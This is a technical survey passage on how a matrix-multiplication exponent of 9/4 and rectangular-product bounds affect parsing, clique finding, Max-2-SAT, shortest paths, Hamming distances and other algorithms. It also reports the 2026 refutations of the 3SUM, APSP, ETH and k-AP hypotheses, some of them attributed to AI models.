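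In 1975 Leslie Valiant found a suitable order of computation. The algorithm first parses each half of the text. The remaining substrings, which start in the first half and end in the second, form a square table that Valiant divided into four smaller squares. The algorithm fills the square with the shortest substrings first, then its two neighbours, and finally the one with the longest. Between these steps it adds the contributions of finished squares. This requires four products of half-size tables, each made up of one Boolean product per grammar rule.

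Each square thus leads to four squares of half the size, so the products at each level take 4/2^(9/4) ≈ 0.84 times as long as those at the level above. All the levels together take about 6.3 times as long as the first, so the total time for a fixed grammar is n^(9/4).

### Cliques

A k-clique is a set of k vertices that are all adjacent to one another. Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak reduced the search for cliques to triangle detection in 1985. For k = 6, they built a new graph with a vertex for every edge of the old one, and joined two vertices if their edges form a 4-clique. A triangle in the new graph corresponds to a 6-clique in the old one. The new graph has up to n² vertices, so with ω = 9/4 the search takes time n^(9/2).

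In general, if 3 divides k, the new graph has a vertex for every clique of size k/3, and the algorithm takes n^(ωk/3) = n^(3k/4) time. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) still gives n^(ωk/3) as the fastest known time for such k. This time is optimal if the k-clique hypothesis is true.

If 3 does not divide k, one can try all choices for one or two vertices and search for the rest of the clique as before. In 2004 Friedrich Eisenbrand and Fabrizio Grandoni improved on this by using groups of unequal size, which lead to rectangular matrices. For k = 4, the groups have two, one and one vertices, and the product has type ω(2,1,1). The October curve gives

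(2·1 + 1·1 + 1·2)²/(4·2·1·1) = 25/8.

The next table compares the two methods. Its last column gives the best proven lower bound on the exponent of the rectangular product, which is the larger of the size bound and 3k/4.

| k | Group sizes | Trying extra vertices one by one | Rectangular product | Lower bound for that product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 3.25 | 3.125 | 3 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 4.25 | 4 | 4 |
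| 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 3, 2, 2 | 5.5 | 5.333 | 5.25 |
| 8 | 3, 3, 2 | 6.5 | 6.125 | 6 |

For five vertices, the algorithm multiplies an n² × n matrix by an n × n² matrix. The rows and columns stand for pairs of adjacent vertices, and the inner index stands for the fifth vertex. This shape is at the end of the range where Amanov and colleagues determined the exponent exactly, since c(a+b) and ab are both 4. The product has n⁴ entries, so ω = 2 would not have made this algorithm faster, but it would have reduced the time for six vertices to n⁴ as well.

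The same products also count cliques. For k = 5, we sum the entries of the product indexed by two pairs that form a 4-clique, then divide by 30, the number of ways to split five vertices into a first pair, a second pair and a single vertex. Nešetřil and Poljak's method also finds any fixed pattern of k vertices. It makes one copy of the vertex set for each vertex of the pattern and joins vertices in different copies wherever they fit the pattern.

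The exactness of the product for k = 5 does not prove an n⁴ lower bound for finding 5-cliques, because an algorithm need not compute all n⁴ entries. Lower bounds on tensor rank do not prove one either. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) notes that the polynomial for counting k-cliques has the largest possible tensor rank, even though grouping evaluates it much faster. Its simplest example of this gap is the polynomial (a₁b₁ + … + a_nb_n)(c₁d₁ + … + c_nd_n), which takes 2n + 1 multiplications but has rank n². For polynomials with more than three groups of variables, an algorithm can first combine some of the groups and use the results in later products, which a tensor rank decomposition does not allow.

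### Maximum 2-satisfiability

The value of ω also affects some exponential-time algorithms. In Max-2-SAT, the input is a list of clauses with at most two variables each, such as "x is true or y is false", and the task is to satisfy as many as possible. Trying all assignments to n variables takes time 2^n.

Ryan Williams found a faster method in 2005. He divided the variables into three groups of n/3 and built a graph with a vertex for each of the 2^(n/3) assignments to each group. Every clause involves at most two groups, so we can assign it to one pair of groups. The weight of an edge between two vertices from different groups is the number of clauses assigned to that pair that the two partial assignments satisfy. A triangle with one vertex from each group represents a full assignment, and its three weights add up to the number of satisfied clauses.

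To find the heaviest triangle, the algorithm tries every combination of three weights. For each, it keeps only the edges with those weights and tests whether a triangle remains. There are polynomially many combinations, so the total time is, up to a polynomial factor,

(2^(n/3))^(9/4) = 2^(3n/4) ≈ 1.682^n.

The August bound on ω gave 1.730^n, and ω = 2 would have given 1.587^n. For 60 variables, 2^(3n/4) is about 3.5 × 10^13, compared with 1.2 × 10^18 assignments. But the matrices would have about 10^12 entries, so the method needs exponential memory. *Accumulating Pruning Constraints* (2026) develops exact polynomial-space algorithms for the same problem.

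Max-2-SAT can now be solved much faster when the number of clauses is at most a constant times n. Such formulas can be translated into an ordinary satisfiability problem with O(n) variables, which the algorithms of October 2026 solve in time 2^o(n). *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes this consequence. But a formula can have about 2n² different two-variable clauses, and the known translations add at least one new variable for every few clauses, so the bound of 2^(3n/4) still matters for dense formulas.

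Williams's grouping fails for clauses with three variables, because one clause can involve all three groups. With four groups, each weight belongs to a triple of vertices, and the problem becomes a search for 4-cliques in a hypergraph whose edges are triples. In November 2026 Alman and colleagues, and separately Fischer, found the first algorithms for this problem that are polynomially faster than exhaustive search, using AI models for most of the work. Fischer's algorithm takes time N^3.99999 for N vertices. It solves Max-3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(0.9999975n), which halves the time of exhaustive search once for every 400,000 variables.

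### From detection back to the full product

The lower bound for matrix multiplication applies to algorithms that compute all n² entries of a product. Triangle detection only requires deciding whether some nonzero entry of A² corresponds to an edge. The derivatives of a circuit that computes the weighted sum over all triangles give the whole product, but this argument doesn't apply to a program that returns yes or no for a graph, because its output can't be differentiated.

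Computing only some entries of a matrix product can be faster than computing them all. Alman and Vassilevska Williams consider multiplying an N × D matrix by a D × N matrix, where D is at most N^(1/18). If we want only N²/√D entries, in positions known beforehand, their algorithm needs N²/D^0.063 operations, which is fewer than the N² entries in the full product. For the largest D, this is N^1.9965 operations.

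The known reduction from Boolean matrix multiplication to triangle detection, by Vassilevska Williams and Williams, turns a triangle-detection exponent of c into a multiplication exponent of 2 + c/3, which is too large a loss to transfer a bound of 9/4. The loss occurs because each search finds at most one entry of the product. If the product has only t ones, we can use larger groups of vertices and fewer searches, which takes time t^(1−c/3)·n^c. This is n^c when t is constant, so there is no loss, but it rises to n^(2+c/3) when t = n². Lillian Lee's 2002 reduction from Boolean multiplication to parsing has the same loss, since it turns a parser that runs in time g·n^c, where g is the size of the grammar, into a multiplication algorithm with exponent 2 + c/3.

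Both reductions do preserve truly subcubic running times, which makes them useful for studying combinatorial algorithms. This is an informal term for methods that avoid the algebraic cancellations of Strassen's identity. The algorithm in *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* (2026) improves on n³ by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of n.

Other graph problems have lower bounds that assume triangle detection, or a variant of it, is hard. An asteroidal triple is a set of three pairwise non-adjacent vertices in which any two are joined by a path that avoids the third and its neighbours. For detecting such triples and several related problems, Dieter Kratsch and Jeremy Spinrad gave algorithms with running times between n^ω and n³, and lower bounds of n^(ω−o(1)) that assume certain variants of triangle detection with "for all" and "there exists" conditions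 are hard. *Asteroidal Triples and Friends in (Likely Necessary) Matrix Multiplication Time* (Nogler and Totschnig, 2026) matches these bounds with algorithms that solve all of the problems in time n^ω, which is now n^(9/4).

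## Shortest paths, common ancestors and Hamming distances

Seidel's algorithm computes all distances in an undirected graph in time n^(9/4), but it doesn't work for directed graphs. The known algorithms for directed graphs combine a rectangular matrix product with a direct search, and a parameter divides the work between them. Faster rectangular products change the best value of this parameter, so we have to recompute the running time from the start. Uznański did this for six problems, including the dynamic matrix inverse described above.

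### Redoing a balance

The calculation has four steps.

1. Write the exponent of each part as a function of the parameter k, where the matrix product has type n × n^k times n^k × n.
2. Replace ω(k) by the October curve, which is 2 for k ≤ 1/2 and 1 + k + 1/(4k) for k ≥ 1/2.
3. Set the two exponents equal and solve for k.
4. Check that the solution lies on the branch of the curve used in step 2.

Multiplying the equation in step 3 by 4k usually gives a quadratic, so many of the new exponents contain square roots. A quadratic can have two solutions, and step 4 rules out the wrong one.

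Sparse matrix multiplication is a simple example. Let A and B be n × n matrices with at most m nonzero entries each. If column k of A has a_k nonzero entries and row k of B has b_k, then index k contributes a_k·b_k products. Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick's 2005 algorithm handles the n^r indices with the most products in one dense rectangular multiplication and computes the remaining products one by one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the numbers √(a_k·b_k) add up to at most m, so the j-th largest is at most m/j. Summing the squares of these bounds over j > n^r shows that at most about m²/n^r products remain to be computed one by one.

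For m = n^1.5, the direct part has exponent 3 − r and the dense part has exponent ω(r). This is the balance used as an example earlier. On the upper branch of the curve,

3 − r = 1 + r + 1/(4r), or 8r² − 8r + 1 = 0.

The solutions are (2 + √2)/4 ≈ 0.854 and (2 − √2)/4 ≈ 0.146. Only 0.854 lies on the upper branch, and it gives a total of n^2.146.

For m up to n^1.25, setting r = 1/2 gives n² operations, the bound mentioned earlier for sparse graphs. This bound is optimal for any algorithm that writes out the product, because one full column in A and one full row in B produce n² nonzero entries.

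### Zwick's algorithm for directed graphs

In 2002 Zwick gave an algorithm for computing the distances between all pairs of vertices in a directed graph whose edges all have length 1. It uses the (min,+)-product of two matrices A and B, which is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the minimum of A_ik + B_kj over all k. If A contains distances from every vertex to a set of intermediate vertices, and B contains distances from these to every vertex, the product gives, for each pair of vertices, the length of the shortest route through the set.

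The algorithm works in stages. Suppose it has computed all distances up to s, and consider a shortest path with at most 3s/2 edges. Every vertex in a stretch of at least s/2 edges around the middle is within distance s of both ends. For example, if s = 4 and the path has six edges, these are the vertices two, three and four edges from the start. If the algorithm has found one such vertex for each pair of endpoints, it can add that vertex's distances to the two ends to get the distance between them.

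A set that contains such a vertex for every pair is called a bridging set. A random set of about a constant times n·(log n)/s vertices is very likely to be a bridging set, because it is unlikely to miss a stretch of s/2 edges. The set can therefore be smaller when the paths are longer. Each stage computes the (min,+)-product through its bridging set and extends the known distances to paths with 3/2 times as many edges, so a graph with a million vertices needs about 35 stages.

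If the bridging set has n^r vertices, ignoring the logarithm, then s is about n^(1−r). There are two ways to compute the product:

- **Direct search:** try every vertex in the bridging set for every pair. This takes n^(2+r) steps.
- **Polynomials:** replace each distance d by the power x^d and multiply the matrices in the ordinary way. If two routes have lengths 1 + 2 and 3 + 1, the corresponding entry is x³ + x⁴, and its lowest exponent, 3, is the minimum. The exponents go up to about s, so the algorithm evaluates the polynomials at about 2s points, multiplies one pair of matrices of numbers for each point, and interpolates. This takes n^(1−r+ω(r)) steps.

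The next table shows the exponents of both methods on the October curve. For r ≥ 1/2 the exponent of the polynomial method simplifies to 2 + 1/(4r).

| Distances in the stage | Size of the bridging set | Polynomials | Direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | n | 2.25 | 3 |
| n^0.25 | n^0.75 | 2.333 | 2.75 |
| n^0.5 | n^0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| n^0.75 | n^0.25 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| n | constant | 3 | 2 |

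The algorithm uses the faster method at each stage. The hardest stage is the one where both take equally long, at the value r = μ with 1 − μ + ω(μ) = 2 + μ, or

ω(μ) = 1 + 2μ.

At μ = 1/2 both sides equal 2, so the total time is n^2.5. The laser method's bounds gave a μ of about 0.5275 and a total time of n^2.5275. For a million vertices, the hardest stage has distances of about 1,000 and a bridging set of about 1,000 vertices. It takes about 10^15 steps by either method, ignoring constants and logarithms.

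Faster matrix multiplication cannot improve this balance further. Computing a product with n² entries takes at least n² operations, so 1 + 2μ ≥ 2 and μ ≥ 1/2. As Alman and Vassilevska Williams note, Zwick's algorithm would have taken n^2.5 time even if ω had been 2.

The method also works for integer weights if the graph has no negative cycles. If the weights go up to n^t in absolute value, the polynomials have degree n^t times higher, and the balance condition becomes ω(r) = 1 + 2r − t. On the upper branch this is r² − tr − 1/4 = 0, so r = (t + √(1 + t²))/2. The total is n^2.640 for weights up to n^(1/4), and it reaches n³ at t = 3/4, where r = 1.

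### Minimum witnesses and common ancestors

A witness for entry (i, j) of a Boolean product AB is an index k with A_ik = B_kj = 1. Finding the smallest witness for every entry leads to the same balance as Zwick's algorithm. The standard method divides the n indices into blocks of n^r and computes one Boolean product for each block, which takes n^(1−r+ω(r)) steps in total. For each entry, it then searches the first block that contains a witness, which takes n^(2+r) steps for all entries. The best choice is r = 1/2, which gives a time of n^2.5. Faster rectangular products cannot lower this either.

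We can use largest witnesses to find a lowest common ancestor for every pair of vertices in a directed acyclic graph. A common ancestor of vertices u and v is a vertex with paths to both, and it is a lowest one if it has no path to another common ancestor. A pair may have several lowest common ancestors, but we need only one. If we number the vertices so that every edge leads from a lower to a higher number, the common ancestor with the highest number is always a lowest one. It is the largest witness for that pair in a Boolean product of reachability matrices, so this approach takes n^2.5 steps.

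In 2021 Fabrizio Grandoni, Giuseppe Italiano and colleagues broke the n^2.5 barrier by dividing the vertices into chains and antichains. A chain is a sequence of vertices in which each has a path to the ones after it, and an antichain is a set in which no vertex has a path to any other. We can remove at most n^x chains of n^(1−x) vertices before no chain that long is left. We then group the remaining vertices by the length of the longest chain that ends at each, which gives at most n^(1−x) antichains.

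The numbering can keep each antichain together, and the order within an antichain doesn't matter because none of its vertices is an ancestor of another. The algorithm therefore only needs to find the last antichain that contains a common ancestor, and it can return any common ancestor in it. It cuts large antichains into pieces of n^x vertices and computes one Boolean product per piece. This takes n^(1−x+ω(x)) steps in total.

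For each vertex u and each chain, the algorithm records the last vertex on the chain that has a path to u. The last common ancestor of u and v on a chain is the earlier of their two records, and the best candidate over all chains is the latest of these common ancestors. This computation is a (max,min)-product, a matrix product that takes minimums instead of multiplying and maximums instead of adding.

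The time for this product also comes from balancing two stages. One can sort the values into g groups and use a Boolean product for each group to find which group contains each output, which takes g·n^ω(x) steps. If the groups are evenly filled, searching the right group for all outputs then takes n^(2+x)/g steps. The best g makes the two stages take equal time, so each takes n^((2+x+ω(x))/2) steps, the geometric mean of the two counts.

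Setting the exponents for antichains and chains equal gives

1 − x + ω(x) = (2 + x + ω(x))/2, or ω(x) = 3x,

and a total exponent of 1 + 2x. This is the balance that Uznański takes from Grandoni and colleagues. On the upper branch, 1 + x + 1/(4x) = 3x, which becomes 8x² − 4x − 1 = 0. The positive solution is x = (1 + √3)/4 ≈ 0.683. This is above 1/2, as required, so the time for finding one lowest common ancestor for every pair is n^((3+√3)/2), or about n^2.366.

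### Hamming distances

The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions where they differ. Suppose we have n strings of length n over an arbitrarily large alphabet and want the distance between every pair. Comparing them letter by letter takes n³ steps.

It is enough to count the positions where two strings agree. We call a letter common at a position if more than n^τ strings have it there, and rare otherwise. The strings contain n² letters in total, so there are at most n^(2−τ) common combinations of position and letter. We build a matrix with a row for each string and a column for each of these combinations, and enter 1 if the string has that letter at that position and 0 otherwise. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose counts the agreements on common letters in time n^(ω(2−τ)). For rare letters, we list all pairs of strings that agree. Each of the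 n² letters matches at most n^τ others, so this takes n^(2+τ) steps.

The best threshold satisfies ω(2 − τ) = 2 + τ. If ρ is the total exponent 2 + τ, this becomes ρ = ω(4 − ρ). Uznański gets the same equation using dominance products, which count the positions where one vector is smaller than another.

Writing k = 4 − ρ for the exponent of the inner dimension, we get

4 − k = 1 + k + 1/(4k), or 8k² − 12k + 1 = 0,

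with the solutions (3 + √7)/4 ≈ 1.411 and (3 − √7)/4 ≈ 0.089. Without the check in step 4 one might choose 0.089 or 1.411 at random. But 0.089 is on the lower branch, where ω(k) is 2 and the equation 4 − k = 2 would require k = 2. The correct solution is 1.411, and ρ = (13 − √7)/4, or about 2.589. For 10,000 strings, a letter counts as common if it occurs in more than about 226 strings at the same position, and the matrix has up to about 442,000 columns.

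### Batched range mode

Di Gravina's algorithm finds the most frequent element in each of Q intervals of an n-element array. Its exponent of 5 − √13 comes from a balance with one more layer. The algorithm divides the array into blocks of length N^d, where N = n + Q.

An interval then consists of whole blocks and two fragments at its ends. For every element in the fragments, the algorithm counts its occurrences in the interval by binary search in a list of its positions. This takes N^(1+d) steps for all intervals, up to logarithmic factors. If the most frequent element does not occur in the fragments, all its occurrences lie in the whole blocks between them. These blocks begin and end at block boundaries, of which there are about N^h, where h = 1 − d.

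The number of occurrences between two boundaries is the difference of two running counts. Finding the largest difference over all elements is a (min,+)-product, and because running counts never decrease, its matrices have a structure that allows a faster algorithm. The hardest case is elements that occur about √N times. There are at most about √N of them, so the matrices have type N^h × N^(1/2) and N^(1/2) × N^h. An ordinary product of this type has exponent

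h·ω(1/(2h)) = h + 1/2 + h²/2.

The algorithm first checks candidate values modulo a number P, using P ordinary products. It then corrects false matches in N^1.5/P steps. With the best P, the exponent is the average of 1.5 and h + 1/2 + h²/2, which is 1 + h/2 + h²/4. Setting this equal to 1 + d = 2 − h gives h² + 6h − 4 = 0, so h = √13 − 3 ≈ 0.606 and the total exponent is 2 − h = 5 − √13. The ratio 1/(2h) is about 0.826, which is on the upper branch.

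Di Gravina starts from Uznański's bound over the complex numbers, but the algorithm has to calculate modulo a prime that grows with the input. Having a fast algorithm for each prime separately is not enough, because the constant in the running time could grow with the prime. Di Gravina therefore fixes the accuracy first and chooses finitely many matrix shapes that approximate all the others. Each shape has a fixed multiplication identity, whose coefficients solve a system of polynomial equations with rational coefficients. If such a system has a complex solution, it also has one in algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with rational coefficients.

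We can store algebraic numbers as short lists of rational numbers. For example, a + b√2 becomes the pair (a, b), and the product of (a, b) and (c, d) is (ac + 2bd, ad + bc). The same rule works modulo any prime. Modulo 7, the product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is (7, 0) = (0, 0), so these pairs do not form a field, but the matrix multiplication identity still holds. As with rational coefficients, the prime only has to exceed a constant that does not depend on the input. The algorithm runs the whole recursion on these lists and reads the first component at the end, so the lists increase the time by one constant factor overall, not by a constant factor at every level.

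### How far the balances can still fall

The October curve is an upper bound, and better rectangular algorithms would lower some of these exponents. To find out by how much, we can repeat each calculation with the lower bound on ω(k), which is the largest of 2, 1 + k and 3(2 + k)/4. For Hamming distances, 4 − k = 3(2 + k)/4 gives k = 10/7 and an exponent of 18/7, or about 2.571. For common ancestors, the bounds 2 and 3(2 + x)/4 both equal 3x at x = 2/3, which gives an exponent of 7/3.

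The table also shows the exponents we would get by cutting every rectangular product into squares and using only ω = 9/4.

| Problem | Squares only | October curve | Limit from the lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed distances, Zwick's algorithm | 2.571 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minimum witnesses | 2.571 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowest common ancestors | 2.455 | 2.366 | 2.333 |
| Hamming distances | 2.625 | 2.589 | 2.571 |
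| Sparse products, m = n^1.5 | 2.2 | 2.146 | 2.143 |
| Batched range mode | 1.406 | 1.394 | 1.393 |

The square value alone would have given Zwick's algorithm a worse exponent than the old 2.5275, because the laser method was already better than cutting into squares for narrow matrices. The exponent for common ancestors has the most room for improvement, about 0.033. But if the October curve is exact, the middle column is the best these algorithms can achieve with arithmetic matrix products.

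Neither the limits nor an exact curve would rule out a different algorithm for the same problem. They also do not apply if someone finds a faster way to multiply matrices of zeros and ones without using an arithmetic circuit.

### Below n^2.5

A different method did better for directed distances. The hardest stage of Zwick's algorithm is a (min,+)-product of an n × √n matrix and a √n × n matrix, which takes n^2.5 steps with either polynomials or direct search. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams showed that we can instead cut it into n products of √n × √n matrices and compute each with their new (min,+) algorithm, which takes N^2.9995 steps for N × N matrices. This stage then takes n^(1+2.9995/2) = n^2.49975 steps. They describe this as the first improvement over Zwick's algorithm that does not come from faster rectangular multiplication.

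The neighbouring stages take almost as long as the hardest one, so the final exponent needs another balance. Suppose that the (min,+)-product takes N^(3−δ) steps. For a bridging set of n^r vertices there are n^(2−2r) square products of side n^r, which take n^(2+r(1−δ)) steps together. This is always faster than direct search. It is as fast as the polynomial method when

2 + r(1 − δ) = 2 + 1/(4r), or r = 1/(2√(1 − δ)).

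This r is slightly above 1/2, so the upper branch applies. The exponent is 2 + √(1 − δ)/2, which is 2.499875 for δ = 0.0005. Uznański gives the result as n^2.4999. A better rectangular curve could still lower the exponent here, but by less than 2 × 10^−8.

The algorithm is deterministic, which required a new way to construct the bridging sets. Zwick's deterministic construction lists a path for each of the n² pairs of vertices. With s vertices per path, this takes n²·s steps, which exceeds n^2.5 when s > √n. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list only walks that start or end in the previous bridging set. There are about n²/s of these, with about s edges each, so listing them takes a little more than n² steps. The bridging sets are also further apart, by a factor of n^γ instead of 3/2, where γ is a small constant.

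Faster (min,+)-products have appeared since. Saha and Ye (2026), in *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP*, reduced the exponent for integer matrices to 2.9963432, which lowers the exponent for directed distances to about 2.4991. Essayag and Zabokritskiy (2026), in *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights*, reached 2.9929729 for graphs with arbitrary real weights. A (min,+)-product with this exponent would lower the exponent for directed distances to about 2.4982. Their algorithm uses ω(1/2) = 2 but gains little from it, since older rectangular bounds give 2.99306273.

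For small δ, the exponent for directed distances falls by only about δ/4. Matching the n^2.25 of Seidel's algorithm for undirected graphs this way would require δ = 3/4, which means computing a (min,+)-product as fast as an ordinary matrix product.

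## Which hardness hypotheses can still be used

A conditional lower bound is a proof that a problem has no algorithm faster than some bound unless a hypothesis is false. Most such proofs for polynomial-time problems used to assume one of a few hypotheses about 3SUM, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) and satisfiability. AI models refuted all of these in October 2026, and several proposed replacements were refuted in November. The hypotheses that contain ω have not been refuted, and they now have 9/4 in place of ω.

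### A reduction from 3SUM to a robot's path

The three-list version of 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether three lists of n numbers contain a, b and c, one from each list, with a + b + c = 0. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no algorithm takes only n^(2−ε) steps for any constant ε > 0. In 1995 Anka Gajentaan and Mark Overmars used it to show that many geometric problems need about n² steps.

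3SUM becomes a problem about collinear points when each a is drawn as the point (2a, 0), each b as (2b, 2) and each c as (−c, 1). The line through (2a, 0) and (2b, 2) crosses height 1 at x = a + b, so the three points are collinear exactly when a + b + c = 0. For example, 3, 4 and −7 give the points (6, 0), (8, 2) and (7, 1), which lie on one line.

The next step turns the three horizontal lines into walls, with a hole half a unit wide at each point. A long rod has to move from a room above the walls to a room below them. It is longer than the diagonal of the space between the outer walls, so at some moment it must stick through all three walls at once. If a line passes through three holes, a + b + c lies strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, and since it is an integer, it must be 0. The rod can therefore get through exactly when the 3SUM instance has a solution, so a planner that handles n wall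 segments in time n^(2−ε) would solve 3SUM in the same time. The known planners take about n² time, so they seemed optimal.

Finding three collinear points on three horizontal lines is equivalent to 3SUM, so the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis gives a faster algorithm for it. For planning the motion of a rod, the reduction goes only from 3SUM to motion planning, so a fast 3SUM algorithm does not help. The best known time is still about n², but the refutation removes the evidence that this is optimal. The same applies to deciding whether any three of n points in the plane are collinear.

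### Selected entries of a thin matrix product

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found the algorithm that refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude then verified the main results in Lean. The algorithm computes N²/√D chosen entries of a thin product (an N × D matrix times a D × N matrix) in less time than it takes to write down the whole product. Computing these entries one by one would take N²·√D operations.

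The algorithm is based on an identity that Schönhage published in 1981. Take numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and y₁, y₂, y₃, and for i and j from 1 to 3 compute the nine products

(x_i + λu_ij)(y_j + λv_ij),

together with the tenth product (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)(y₁ + y₂ + y₃). For small λ, each of the nine is x_i·y_j up to a vanishing error. Now choose the u_ij so that they add up to zero in every column, and the v_ij so that they add up to zero in every row. The sum of the nine products minus the tenth is then exactly λ² times the sum of all u_ij·v_ij. We can set enough of these numbers to zero to leave a dot product of two arbitrary vectors of length four. Ten multiplications thus do the work of 13, nine for a column times a row and four for a dot product.

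As in Strassen's method, the algorithm applies the identity recursively, which produces a tree with ten branches at every level and single multiplications at its leaves. Computing an entry x_i·y_j requires only one of the ten branches, but computing the dot product requires all of them. An inner product of length D = 4^ℓ uses the dot product at ℓ levels, so it requires 10^ℓ leaves, or about D^1.66. For a single entry, this is more multiplications than computing it directly. But most leaves contribute to many entries, and the algorithm skips those that contribute to none of the chosen entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with other identities, including Coppersmith and Winograd's, without success.

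A trick that Michael Fredman introduced in 1976 shows why shortest paths lead to a sparse set of entries. Suppose we want the (min,+)-product of two n × n matrices A and B. We cut A into strips of d columns and B into the matching strips of d rows. For every position (i, j) we choose a trial index k in the strip and count the indices k′ that give a smaller sum, meaning that

A_ik′ + B_k′j < A_ik + B_kj, or equivalently A_ik′ − A_ik < B_kj − B_k′j.

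For a fixed k, the left side of the rearranged inequality depends only on the row and the right side only on the column. After some sorting, the counts become entries of a thin matrix product. Each of the d values of k has its own product, from which we need only the entries whose trial index is k. We therefore need n² entries in total, an average of n²/d per product. A randomised search uses these counts to find the smallest sum.

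This method solves APSP with real weights in expected time n^2.998. For integer weights, a deterministic algorithm reduces APSP to Exact Triangle, the problem of finding a triangle whose three edge weights sum to zero, which can be solved in time n^2.9983. The reduction from APSP preserves a third of the saving in the exponent and the reduction from 3SUM preserves half, so APSP takes time n^2.9995 and 3SUM takes n^1.9992. Ignoring constants, the 3SUM algorithm is twice as fast as a quadratic one only when n reaches 2^1250.

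None of this depends on ω = 9/4. The identity is from 1981, the method for applying it to thin matrices is from 1982, and the algorithm would work just as well if ω were 2. The algorithm also refuted the hypotheses for directed graphs with unit edge lengths and for cliques of zero, minimum or maximum total weight. For the weighted cliques, it improves on the hypothesized n^k time by a small fixed power of n.

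### 3SUM without matrix products

*3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) gives a randomised algorithm for integer 3SUM that avoids matrix multiplication. The algorithm first reduces the numbers modulo a random prime and represents each result by the set of positions of its binary 1s. If two numbers have no 1 in the same position, adding them involves no carrying, so the set for the sum is the union of their sets. For example, 0101 + 1010 = 1111 (5 + 10 = 15).

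For each c, the algorithm then checks whether the set for c splits into one set from the first list and one from the second. It uses sums over subsets, computed by inclusion–exclusion and only as far as the given values of c require. Most pairs involve a carry, so the algorithm repeatedly applies random linear maps to the numbers until any solution is very likely to have appeared at least once without one.

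The same approach refutes the k-SUM hypothesis for odd k. For 5-SUM, for example, we can form two lists of n² pairwise sums and keep a third list of n single numbers. This gives a 3SUM instance that takes n³ time to solve directly. Chan and colleagues reduce this to n^(3−ε) for some constant ε > 0. When k is even, the lists do not divide in this way, and nobody has improved on the standard n² time for 4-SUM by a polynomial factor.

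### Satisfiability and its successor

SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) also fell in October. ETH was the hypothesis that 3-SAT, satisfiability for formulas with three literals per clause, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms that, for any fixed clause width, count the satisfying assignments in time

2^O(n·log log n/√log n).

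If we ignore the constant hidden by the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent equals n at n = 2^16 and falls to n/2 only at n = 2^256.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, point out that this running time is consistent with an older hypothesis. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. Under this Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), many of the old lower bounds hold in a slightly weaker form. For vertex cover, for example, ETH ruled out time 2^o(n), while SH rules out 2^(n^(1−ε)).

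But SH cannot replace SETH for polynomial-time problems, as the usual reduction from satisfiability to Orthogonal Vectors shows. Orthogonal Vectors is the problem of deciding whether two lists of 0/1 vectors contain a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same position. The reduction splits the n variables of a formula into two halves and creates a vector for each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to each half. Each vector has one coordinate per clause, which is 0 if the half-assignment satisfies the clause and 1 otherwise. Two vectors, one from each half, are orthogonal exactly when their half-assignments together satisfy the formula.

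With N = 2^(n/2) vectors in each list, an N^(2−ε)-time algorithm would solve satisfiability in time 2^((1−ε/2)n), which SETH ruled out. SH does not rule out this running time or even much shorter ones. But the reduction works for clauses of any width, while the October algorithms save time only for fixed widths. The hypothesis that satisfiability with clauses of unrestricted width needs time 2^n, up to a polynomial factor in the number of clauses, is still open, as Brunner and colleagues note. It implies that no algorithm solves Orthogonal Vectors in time N^(2−ε) multiplied by a polynomial in the dimension.

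### A replacement that lasted a few weeks

Soon after the 3SUM hypothesis was refuted, Fischer (2026), in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems*, proposed the k-AP hypothesis as a new basis for the geometric lower bounds. The k-AP problem is to decide whether a set of integers between 1 and N contains k equally spaced numbers, which form an arithmetic progression. Trying every choice of the first two numbers takes N² steps, and the hypothesis was that for k ≥ 4 no algorithm takes N^(2−ε) steps for any ε > 0.

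The old proofs hardly change. Points at heights 1, 2, …, k lie on a line exactly when their horizontal coordinates form an arithmetic progression, so the robot's rod must now pass through k walls instead of three. Fischer restored quadratic lower bounds for 19 problems this way, including finding a hole in a union of triangles. One argument for the hypothesis was that Strassen-like methods had never worked for problems that combine four inputs.

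In November Fischer himself refuted the k-AP hypothesis, using his faster algorithm for hypercliques. A hyperclique is the analogue of a clique in a hypergraph whose edges are sets of h vertices. The hyperclique hypothesis was that finding a hyperclique with k vertices takes time n^k for k > h ≥ 3. Finding four equally spaced numbers reduces to finding a 4-vertex hyperclique in a hypergraph whose edges are triples, with about √N vertices.

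*The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* solves this 4-clique problem in time n^3.957, which gives N^1.979 for four equally spaced numbers. The October bounds on matrix multiplication mattered because the algorithm's main step is a product of type (2.1156, 1.2044, 1.7957), and the older bounds would not have brought the time below n⁴. If ω were 2, the time would be n^3.8. The 19 geometric problems are now in the same position as after the refutation of 3SUM, with no faster algorithms and no conditional lower bound from either hypothesis.

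Alman and Vassilevska Williams suggest two other replacements for 3SUM and APSP. One is to keep the old hypotheses but restrict them to combinatorial algorithms. It is unclear what this would exclude, and Chan and colleagues leave open whether their own 3SUM algorithm counts as combinatorial.

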